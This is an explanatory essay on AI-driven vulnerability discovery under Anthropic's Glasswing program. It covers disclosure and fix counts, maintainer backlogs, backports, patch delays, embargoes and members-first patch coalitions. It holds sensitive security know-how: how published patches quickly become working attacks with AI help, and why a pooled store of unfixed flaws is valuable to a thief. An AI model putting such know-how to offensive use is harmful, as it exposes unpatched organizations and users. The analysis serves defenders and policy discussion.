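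More importantly, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any reduction in attacks. Before the launch, the 13 partners together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If the partners disclose another 230 a month that no attacker was using, the share drops to 1.1% even though attackers exploit as many as before. This seems to be what happened, since the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month and the number of zero-days at about four.

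This suggests that attackers didn't use the additional disclosures against people who were slow to install the fixes. But it doesn't show that users suffered fewer attacks. With so few zero-days a month, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of more than 80%. Any benefit may also take time to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch. The result could also change once attackers have a model as good as Mythos Preview. By Mosk's count, the number of partner flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, which gives attackers more flaws they could exploit.

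These numbers leave out some of the benefits. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but had no flaws in the public catalog in April or May. A company that fixes its own servers protects its customers at once, without their having to install anything, and often has nothing to disclose. JPMorganChase, whose internal software other people don't install, also had no flaws in the catalog, before or after the launch. The model also helped one bank in the program stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a benefit that went mostly to the people involved rather than to other banks.

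### Makers of other software

Companies without the model got some protection too, because they also use Windows, Linux or Cisco equipment. Their own products benefited less. If a Chinese company makes a router with a flaw in its login page, a safer version of Windows doesn't fix it. In this respect the model was an excludable defense, and Anthropic decided which companies could use it.

The excluded firms could still find and fix flaws with other tools. Anthropic's customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool in the spring. Oracle, which isn't among the 13, disclosed 28 flaws per month before the launch, 67 per month in April and May, and 719 per month from June to September, more than any of the 13. Oracle may have been using Mythos Preview by then, since Anthropic hasn't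 named the organizations it added in June, or it may have used other tools.

Some excluded firms might have gained less from the model than the partners did. Anthropic chose organizations with enormous amounts of widely used code, and most of them have large security teams to check what a model reports. Even among the partners, the gains were uneven. Google went from 70 flaws a month to 671 after June, while CrowdStrike stayed below one. The average effect is still at least a doubling when any single partner is left out, so the result doesn't depend on Google alone. But we can infer little from it about the hundredth or two-hundredth firm to get the model, which may have less code that matters and fewer people to fix it.

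### Researchers who moved to other code

Companies without the model may also have gained if independent researchers moved to searching those companies' software for flaws. Large software makers run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Once Microsoft has a model searching Windows, a researcher is more likely to spend weeks on a flaw that Microsoft has already found, and may earn more by searching other companies' software.

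Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that background, relative to their earlier records. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese makers' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Their reports on Chinese software also rose, though only a few researchers account for that result.

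This spillover was unplanned. Anthropic gave the partners the model so they could protect their own products and open-source code, and neither Anthropic nor the partners paid anyone to examine Adobe's or Samsung's software. If the researchers moved to that software because the partners had become harder to compete with, some of the benefit reached companies that had been refused the model.

The benefit was small, though. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code had each been finding only about 0.02 flaws a month in other non-Chinese makers' code. Multiplying that rate by two and a half adds roughly 30 flaws a month across the group, less than 1% of the 3,300 or so that appeared in those makers' software each month before the launch. The estimates are also imprecise. The fall in reports on the partners' code could be anywhere from 7% to 80%, and the rise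 elsewhere from 12% to more than fivefold.

The 57% figure compares one set of experienced researchers with another, and part of it may reflect a decline that had already begun in 2025. But outside researchers as a whole reported about three times as many flaws in the partners' code after the launch, an average of 54 a month for each partner, up from 18. Most of the increase came from people with no reported flaws in 2024.

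The large number of newcomers makes it less clear why the experienced researchers moved. If the partners' own searches had made their code a poor place to look, we might expect newcomers to avoid it too. Perhaps public AI models made it easy for beginners to report flaws in famous products, and the experienced researchers left as much because of the beginners as because of the partners' security teams. In that case, some of the shift would have happened without Glasswing. Mosk's data include who reported each flaw but not why they chose that code, so we can't tell from the data whether this happened.

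Researchers who move also tend to go where someone will pay or credit them. A large company that was refused the model can attract them by raising its bounties. The maintainers of a library that only small clinics use probably can't, so the spillover may not reach their code, which the model's holders also have little reason to search.

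## What stops a fix to open-source code from reaching everyone?

In the invented example with nine holders, everyone installs each fix as soon as a holder publishes it. In practice, several other people have to act before a fix reaches everyone, and most of them have never heard of the holder.

Claude Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. A website proves its identity with a digitally signed file called a certificate, and wolfSSL didn't check some signatures properly. According to Anthropic, the model built an attack that forges certificates, so a criminal could run a fake bank website that looks genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the library, but a router that contains the old code stays vulnerable until its manufacturer releases an update and its owner installs it.

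Programmers call the original project "upstream" and the products and users that depend on it "downstream". A fix like this one takes seven steps.

| Step | Who must act | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone with a capable AI | Computing time |
| Checking | Security researchers | Hours spent reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is |
| Reporting | The finder and the maintainer | Writing, reading and sorting reports |
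| Repair | The maintainer | Hours or days of work on code that few others understand |
| Release | The maintainer | Copying the fix into every version that people still use |
| Inclusion in products | Companies whose products contain the code | Updating, testing and re-releasing each product |
| Installation | Each owner | Interruptions, and the risk that the update breaks something |

### Counting the fixes

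Anthropic searches open-source projects itself, while the Glasswing partners search their own products. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2 on a public dashboard.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates, meaning every possible flaw that a model flagged | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
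| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, so not all the reported flaws are among the confirmed ones. It sent the other 1,862 after a review, which means more than 4,000 confirmed findings hadn't gone out as reviewed reports. Some of these duplicated other reports, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to send them.

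VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes, 217, by using a different Anthropic record, a public ledger with one coded entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. On November 2, the ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to send 193 to maintainers. Maintainers had received the other 4,866, but the ledger showed no fix for them.

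In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes the 5,276 as validated, but many of them come from the reports that no outside firm reviewed. Poireault also gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

The 217 is probably far too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two records and noted that the 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The gap between the two counts has also grown. In early September the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By November the dashboard count had risen by 208 and the ledger count by only 15. Garrity, who tracks Glasswing for VulnCheck, has also found 442 flaws credited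 to Anthropic in the CVE List, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Even the 629 may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding, but VulnCheck takes duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits.

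Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the reported flaws. On May 22, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, as Coopersmith noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November they had fixed 629, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, since more than half entered the ledger after early September. But about 2,300 were older, and even if all 629 fixes were for those, more than 70% of them would still be open.

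None of these figures covers the partners' own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for Glasswing, but there is no public count of how many the partners have fixed.

More holders of defensive AI would do little for the projects that Anthropic already searches, where about 31,600 candidate vulnerabilities have had no outside review. A new holder might find more by searching projects that nobody has scanned, but the maintainers of those projects would then face a similar backlog of reports.

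### Checking and reporting

Anthropic pays six outside firms to check reported flaws. A researcher reproduces each flaw, judges its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainer. By late May the firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Without these checks, maintainers would have received about 160 false reports and almost 500 that overstated a flaw's severity.

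The firms couldn't keep up, so in October Anthropic began offering to bypass them and send reports directly to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that searches a project's code and sends its maintainers reports that no human has reviewed. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic intends the service for those that already keep up with serious reports.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked into, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still undecided. So he had rejected about three quarters of the reports he had finished judging.

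radare2 is a free tool for taking apart compiled programs to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby. That person, who writes as pancake, signed up for OSS Scanner and received 372 reports two weeks later, at one in the morning. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, reports testing every one of them and finding no false positives. pancake had already fixed everything that an OpenAI program, Daybreak, found earlier in the year, so a second AI was well worth having.

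The two maintainers may have been applying different tests. Each radare2 report came with a reproducer, a small file or script that triggers the flaw, so pancake could run it and watch the program fail. Stenberg was deciding whether each report described a vulnerability, which is a stricter test. If a program crashes only when its own user gives it a broken settings file, the bug is real but an attacker may gain nothing from it. AI can increasingly prove that a program fails, but whether the failure matters depends on how people use the program and what its maintainers promise them. So far, models tend to overrate how serious these failures are. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

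Correct reports can also be a burden if several people send the same ones. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a private mailing list for security reports, where senders can't see what others have already sent. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, according to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). The maintainers of OpenSSL, another encryption library, now get about 70 security reports and inquiries a month, up from about nine.

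Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month for security work. Reading a report takes one hour and fixing the flaw takes four more. If one AI holder sends eight correct reports, the maintainer can read and fix all eight. If a second holder reports the same eight flaws, reading takes 16 hours and leaves time for only six fixes. If five holders report them, reading takes all 40 hours and leaves no time for fixes.

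In the nine-holder example, a holder who found only what others had found added misuse risk but didn't slow the repairs. Here, each redundant holder also slows the repairs, because maintainers spend time on duplicate reports. They would lose less time if they could spot duplicates quickly or had an AI to group them. Public reports also help because senders can check for earlier ones, but attackers can read them too. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public.

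Holders can instead sort more of the findings themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This was less than 5% of the raw findings, or about 16 reports per project.

### Repair

Mozilla could fix 271 Firefox flaws in a single version because it has a large paid staff. According to pancake, who maintains radare2, more than 100 developers worked on the effort for about two months, or fewer than three fixes each. By contrast, pancake had 372 reports to handle alone, and radare2's rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

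NowSecure, pancake's employer, agreed to free up a couple of weeks for the repairs. pancake then fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days with help from several AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra. In May, by comparison, Anthropic found that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average to fix. Much of that time may be waiting, since a maintainer with a day job can't start on a report right away.

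AI made this work faster, but it still required someone who knew the code. Anthropic had included suggested patches with the reports, but pancake often had to rework them. Some patches fixed a symptom but not its cause. Others ignored a design decision that mattered to the repair, or missed similar bugs in nearby code. When pancake searched for those similar bugs, the 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program.

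Few projects have a maintainer whose employer will pay for two weeks of repairs. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Maintainers will soon have less time for each report. Until now, Anthropic has generally given them 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw they haven't fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. For serious flaws already past the 90 days, maintainers get 30 more days before Anthropic publishes them. Anthropic announced the change on November 16, a week after VulnCheck's criticism, and didn't mention VulnCheck. It hadn't answered Poireault's request for comment on the criticism by November 11, when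 the article appeared.

Anthropic argues that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. If attackers will find it anyway, users are better off knowing, because they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. A deadline also helps if a maintainer has time to fix a flaw but keeps putting it off. But it can't speed up a maintainer who already spends every free evening on repairs, and if that person misses the deadline, attackers who hadn't found the flaw will learn about it. Anthropic plans to reduce this problem by sending a patch where it can, agreeing on a pace before it sends many reports to one project, and allowing more time for software that is hard to update. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

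### Release

A flaw can remain in the version people use even after maintainers have fixed it. Maintainers usually make changes in the main copy of the code, called the main branch, and publish numbered releases from time to time. Suppose they fix a flaw in the main branch in March, but build April's release from an older copy because the main branch also contains unfinished features. The release will have the flaw unless someone backports the fix, which means copying it into the older code.

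Maintainers often forget to copy security fixes into the released versions they still support. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes looking for security fixes that are in a project's main branch but missing from its latest release. Nisimi puts the number "in the thousands", including fixes for serious flaws in popular projects. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. But only they know which old versions they still support, so someone has to copy the fixes by hand or set up a program to do it, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features.

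A missing backport can be more dangerous than a flaw nobody has noticed, because an attacker can find the fix on the public main branch and use it to attack the release that lacks it. The note attached to a fix often includes a security advisory number, which makes the fix easier to find. One capable searcher could look for missing backports in thousands of projects, as Nisimi does, and tell the maintainers. This doesn't require a restricted model, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

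### Products and installation

A released fix can take a long time to reach the wolfSSL router because each company that handles the router's software has to wait for the one before it. A chip maker might include wolfSSL in the software it supplies with its chips, a manufacturer might build that software into the router, and an internet provider might adapt the router's software for its customers. If each company takes three weeks to update and test its version, customers get the fix nine weeks after wolfSSL's maintainers release it.

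Modern applications often contain many open-source components, and each one needs its own patch and re-release, in sequence, according to six experts writing for the Association for Computing Machinery (summarized in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). The experts add that the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with a list of their components, so a company may not know that its product contains a vulnerable library. AI could help by identifying components and testing updates.

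Finally, the owner of each device has to install the update. The patch to wolfSSL is a public good, but installing it is a private act that protects only the owner's devices. If a hospital installs the patch on its patient monitors, the monitors in the next hospital are as vulnerable as before. The hospital also has to do the work of installing it, which may include taking monitors out of use, testing the new software and dealing with anything that stops working.

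The maker of a phone or browser can do almost all of this automatically. Elsewhere, installation is slow. Even flaws that attackers are known to be using typically take three months to patch, according to research by the financial firm Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Anthropic will soon publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45, so many owners may still be running the old version when the details come out.

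Attackers haven't made much use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic is credited with finding. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let strangers read a site's database.

Giving more people AI that finds vulnerabilities wouldn't speed up the installation of fixes. Owners who need help with updates could use software that tests them and reverses any that cause trouble. This software would be far less useful to an attacker than a tool that finds new flaws.

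### Too few holders or too few people to fix the flaws?

In late 2026, widely used open-source code mainly lacks people who can check and repair flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged at least 3,000 reports for which Anthropic knew of no fix. They will have rejected some of these, as Stenberg did, but it's hard to see how another outsider searching for flaws would help with the rest.

Some organizations that have the AI also lack people to fix the flaws it finds. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used leading AI models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. These banks need engineers or a patch from someone else.

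A new holder of defensive AI can still be valuable if it makes the repairs itself. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks in the spring, while open-source maintainers had by then fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code, since a company can fix its own software directly, but open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who must first receive and assess a report.

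This is a reason to spread some kinds of AI more widely than others. A few holders of the strongest vulnerability-finding model can find more flaws in shared code than its maintainers can handle, so there is little reason to accept the misuse risk of giving it to many more outsiders. Maintainers benefit from AI that helps them understand reports and write and test patches, and pancake did this with models already on general sale. If future models write patches that need no reworking, maintainers will spend less time on repairs, and more of the delay will come from approving fixes, updating products and installing the updates.

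### Who pays for repairs

Most users of open-source software pay nothing toward its upkeep, and the money that does come in is unevenly distributed. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, according to Zorz. The Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million.

Much of the new help comes as free use of AI. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers. The fund will support repairs to widely used projects, methods of automating repairs that other projects can copy, and efforts to protect software against whole classes of attack. Individual maintainers can also apply for six free months of Anthropic's Claude Ultra subscription. By August, Anthropic had donated $4 million in cash to open-source security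 organizations, about a ninth of the value of the credits.

Credits are useful to someone like pancake, who had two weeks free and used AI throughout the repairs, but much less useful to a maintainer who has no time to use them. Cash can pay for the maintainer's time, or for an engineer to sort reports before they reach the maintainer. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort reports.

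The US government began a program called Gold Eagle in July. It is meant to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinates their repair. If researchers sent their findings there, it could combine duplicates before maintainers saw them, which would help with the problem Torvalds described. But the White House said the program would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so it may not bring maintainers new money.

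Companies that depend on open-source code have also begun organizing repairs themselves, through projects such as Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. They can pay engineers to do work that volunteers have no time for, and they may want their members or customers to get the results first.

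## Can a fix for shared software be reserved for a few?

A company that repairs an open-source library for itself usually doesn't have to show anyone else the repair. Permissive licenses, such as the MIT License, let it sell the repaired version without publishing the changed code. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, is stricter, because anyone who receives a modified program has a right to its source code and may pass it on. But it doesn't oblige the company to give the program to anyone. So whoever writes a patch can often choose, at least for a while, whether it is a public good or a club good.

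### Two precedents from Windows

Microsoft has long had this choice with Windows, whose code it owns. In 2005 it began requiring a genuine copy to download most updates, but it kept sending security fixes to unlicensed copies. Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modeled the decision in *Let the Pirates Patch?* (2008). Withholding patches leads some pirates to buy a license, but unpatched machines can infect those of paying customers, who then value the software less. In the model, withholding tends to be more profitable when many people are inclined to pirate, while giving patches to everyone is more profitable when installing them is cheap enough.

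Microsoft, by contrast, limited new Windows 10 security patches to customers who signed up for them after free support ended in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of PCs still ran the system. Businesses paid $61 per device for the first year, with the price set to double each year after that. Consumers could get another year for $30, and some could get it free. Patches are non-rival, so PCs go without them because of the fee rather than scarcity. But the fee helps pay the engineers and gives people a reason to move to a newer version. Windows 10 and 11 also share a lot of code, so an attacker can study a Windows 11 patch to find a flaw that is still open on Windows 10 PCs whose owners didn't sign up.

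Reserving a fix for a few is harder when the software is open source. Anyone else who finds the same flaw can write a fix and give it away, so a private patch excludes others only until someone does.

### Athena, Lightwell and Akrites

Chainguard, which sells ready-built copies of open-source packages, announced a coalition called Athena on June 16, 2026. Its founding members included JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* (2026). Members search for flaws with whatever AI they have, including restricted models, and submit what they find through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates and builds a repaired version of each package. Members can install these private versions for 30 days before anyone discloses the flaws, according to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to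 protect open source software from AI attacks*. On disclosure day, all customers of Chainguard's paid library service get the patches too.

Most other people have to wait for the original project to release the fix. If a flaw exists only in old versions, Chainguard publishes the patch for everyone on disclosure day. If the project is still vulnerable, Chainguard gives the fix to Akrites, a separate effort that takes it to the maintainers. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* estimates that such coordination, done well, might reach half of the projects at best.

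Athena also gives outsiders some protection during the 30 days. Network and security companies in the coalition receive details of the flaws early, so they can block attacks before the attacks reach a vulnerable computer. Chainguard gives the example of a rural water plant that has no security team and won't patch in time. But Chainguard goes too far in promising that everyone stays protected. A filter at Cloudflare helps the plant only if the plant's traffic passes through Cloudflare, so this protection is excludable too.

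IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced the second arrangement, Lightwell, in May. Red Hat described a $5 billion commitment, more than 20,000 engineers and eleven early adopters, all of them financial companies. Lightwell now has two paid services. The first is a catalog of more than 6,500 repaired packages. The second lets customers submit flaws and request repairs under an embargo, a period in which only a chosen group knows about a flaw or its patch. Red Hat has opened the embargo service only to qualified financial firms so far, and plans to add government, healthcare and telecommunications.

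Red Hat also submits its fixes to the original projects, but paying members get them first. Julio Guijarro, its technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described this order in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*. The company hadn't decided how long everyone else would wait. It wanted to give customers time to patch without leaving others exposed for too long, and it had to satisfy regulators.

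Part of what Lightwell sells is backporting, which means adding a fix to an older version of a library. Many companies run a version that is years old and can't easily switch to the newest one. If the newest version already contains the fix, backporting saves the customer work without keeping the fix from outsiders, who can still upgrade. An embargo on a flaw that the newest version also contains is a stronger form of exclusion, because outsiders can't protect themselves by upgrading.

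The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on June 25 with 19 founding participants, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat. The Akrites response team gathers reports, checks them and prepares a patch. Perron (2026), who directs the team, says in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that it will try to involve maintainers early and use existing disclosure channels. One of these is a private mailing list that gives the groups that package Linux time to test a fix before its public release. When a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will release the fix itself.

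| | Athena | Lightwell | Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits findings | Members, using any AI they have | Customers of the embargo service; IBM and Red Hat also search | Members |
| Who gets the patch first | Members, 30 days before disclosure | Paying customers | Maintainers, and packagers who prepare the release |
| When outsiders get it | When the project releases it, or on disclosure day for flaws only in old versions | When the project accepts and releases it, with no fixed date | On disclosure day |
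| Who pays | Chainguard's customers | Subscribers, and IBM and Red Hat as investors | Members, with money and engineers, and the Alpha-Omega fund |

*Patching the Commons*, a comparison based on the groups' own announcements, classes Athena and Lightwell as members-first and Akrites as equal, because Akrites keeps each flaw secret from everyone else until a single disclosure date. But Akrites has also promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, and its launch announcement leaves unclear whether operators would get those patches before the disclosure date. If a power company gets the patch on the same day as everyone else, with engineers to help install it, the arrangement is still equal. If it gets the patch a week early, Akrites has a first tier too, though one based on public need instead of payment.

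### Why a patch can endanger people who don't have it

The best argument for early access is that publishing a patch helps attackers. For example, when a maintainer adds a missing length check, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where it was missing.

Companies that sell closed software can reduce this problem by releasing a patch and holding back the explanation. Under its *vulnerability disclosure policy*, for instance, the security firm Trail of Bits normally waits 30 days after users can get a patch before publishing the details. But an open-source patch itself contains most of the details.

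AI has made reading patches much faster. Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* reports that in the company's own experiments, a public advisory became a working attack in under an hour, without any published attack code to copy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays a similar report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. A hospital that needs three weeks to test an update can't install it before such attacks begin unless it gets the patch well before publication.

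The founders of Akrites make the same point in their open letter, quoted in *The "Akrites" vulnerability-mitigation project launches*. They say they will judge success by how many systems have the patch installed, not by how many patches they publish.

Chainguard also cites an estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is public. This supports early access less than it may seem to, because the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and they had often found these before any defender. If attackers already know about a flaw, holding back the patch for another month protects the members but leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

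### Can anyone keep the secret?

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, doubts that a flaw found by AI is secret. If one company's model can find it, another's can too, and an embargo may only delay the fix. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation said in April that he was tempted to stop using embargoes for such flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) replied that he was increasingly doing so already, and Lang (2026), who works at Red Hat, pointed to duplicate findings as further evidence.

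One developer replied to Corbet that this is true mainly of the easy bugs, and that once those are gone, someone who knows the project well has to guide the model to anything serious. *PROBE* is consistent with this, since other models rarely found the bugs that one model always missed. A defender could use this to decide which flaws to embargo. If several cheap models find a flaw on nearly every attempt, it's safer to assume that attackers have it. If finding it took weeks of expert work, a short embargo is more likely to hold. Another developer added that maintainers need some private time to look for similar bugs, because the first patch will lead attackers to those as well.

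Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, objects to early-notice lists for other reasons. He thinks all of them leak, and asks why governments would otherwise allow them to exist. He also sees no fair way to decide who belongs on a list when the whole world runs the software.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with membership. Athena's page shows 28 members. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a given flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. With 200 members, it would be 87%. The 1% figure is invented, but the example shows why a club can't protect most of the world by expanding its membership.

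Defenders of the lists reply that a leak usually leaves people no worse off than if nobody had received early notice. They also say a list can be useful without being perfectly fair, because a handful of Linux distributions serve most users. The Copy Fail flaw shows what can happen without early notice. Its discoverers told the kernel developers but not the distributions, then published a working attack in late April, when most distributions still had no fixed package. Debian's volunteers released a fixed package on April 30, about nine hours after a corrected kernel came out for the version they use.

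This reply works better for Debian than for a bank, because Debian uses early access to a patch to prepare an update for all its users, while a bank mostly protects itself. Cloudflare is in between, since it can protect millions of websites but only those that use its service. The case for early notice is therefore much stronger for organizations that pass protection on to others than for those that only protect themselves.

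The Dirty Frag flaw shows a different way for an embargo to fail. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the Linux security team, which set an embargo until May 12 so that patches would be ready. Following normal Linux practice, developers made a code change in public without mentioning its security implications. On May 7 an outsider noticed the change, worked out what it fixed and published the result. Kim then disclosed everything before all the patches were ready. The outsider, who goes by Trevor, told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that they had used no AI and hadn't known about the embargo.

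The secret might not have lasted anyway. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws involved nine hours after Kim did. Kroah-Hartman told Stanley's discussion group that different people often report the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

Athena's private builds would have prevented the leak through the public code change, but not the independent discovery. Greg Dahlman, another developer, thinks abandoning embargoes wouldn't help much either, because repairs would still lag behind discovery.

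### Who gains from a 30-day head start?

An invented example shows how much it matters when attackers find the flaw. Suppose 10,000 organizations use a library, and 1,000 of them belong to a club. Club members have installed the patch by day 0, and the public gets it on day 30. Outsiders then take ten days to install it. Attackers need one day to turn a published patch into an attack. Once they have an attack, they break into one in every 1,000 still-vulnerable organizations each day.

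If everyone gets the patch on day 0 instead, attackers have a working attack on day 1 and everyone, including the members, is vulnerable until day 10. It no longer matters whether an attacker would have found the flaw independently on day 10 or day 40.

| Arrangement | Break-ins at members | Break-ins at outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the patch on day 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Members first, attacker finds the flaw on day 40 | 0 | 81 |
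| Members first, attacker finds the flaw on day 10 | 0 | 270 |

If the attacker is slow, the head start prevents nine break-ins among members and causes no extra ones among outsiders, who are still exposed for nine days, just a month later. But if the attacker finds the flaw on day 10, outsiders are exposed for 30 days, and total break-ins rise from 90 to 270. The head start reduces expected break-ins only if the chance of this early discovery is below about 5%.

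The result is very different if the club contains 9,000 of the 10,000 organizations. Publishing the patch immediately still leads to 90 break-ins, while the head start reduces the total to nine if the attacker is slow and 30 if the attacker is fast. But when the attacker finds the flaw early, the 1,000 organizations outside the club, which may be small clinics and schools, suffer 30 break-ins instead of the nine they would suffer if the patch were published immediately.

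Members gain whether the attacker is fast or slow, so they have little reason to keep the embargo short. In the example, however, all members had installed the patch by day 0, so they gained nothing from the next 30 days. If the public received the patch on day 7, outsiders would suffer 81 break-ins whether the attacker found the flaw on day 10 or day 40. In practice, some members, such as a large bank, may need weeks to install a patch, but each extra week helps only those slower members and raises the risk for every outsider.

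If network filters stopped four fifths of attacks on outsiders, the 270 break-ins would fall to 54, fewer than if the patch were published immediately without filters. But if the filters were ready when everyone got the patch on day 0, outsiders would suffer only about 16. The companies that build filters therefore need a short head start, but that doesn't justify making the public wait a month for the patch.

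Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested several of these ideas in October. The security firm Wiz reported them on August 24, and the PHP project planned to release patches to everyone on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' catalog numbers began circulating online. That evening Calif, another firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly posted a video of its attack using them. The project moved the release up to October 21.

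Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out and about three days before the catalog numbers spread, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either someone had found a flaw independently or the secret had escaped earlier than the known leak. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that Cloudflare turned on filters at 3:02 UTC on October 21, about eleven hours before the patches were due. The expected wave of mass hacking largely didn't happen, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). The embargo probably allowed time to prepare the patches, but its last days were also the most dangerous, since rumors were spreading and website owners had nothing to install.

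### The value of a pile of unfixed flaws

The flaws an organization collects under embargo are also worth stealing. The Akrites letter says an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package is "in effect, a weapon". A thief who copied a large collection of these flaws would get much of the benefit of a restricted vulnerability-finding model without access to the model. The risk of misuse therefore depends on who receives the findings as well as who holds the AI.

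Chainguard acknowledges this danger, calling a single pool of everyone's findings a "skeleton key for the whole internet". It argues instead for a few large pools. Dozens of pools would have conflicting embargoes on the same libraries, so one group's disclosure would expose flaws another group was still keeping secret. A small pool may also be unable to afford good security.

To address the fear of theft, it proposes that the pool be "a flow", with findings leaving as fast as they arrive. The pool's size is roughly the number of findings that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one stays. If 100 arrive each day and stay for 30 days, a thief could take 3,000 findings. Cutting the stay to ten days reduces that to 1,000.

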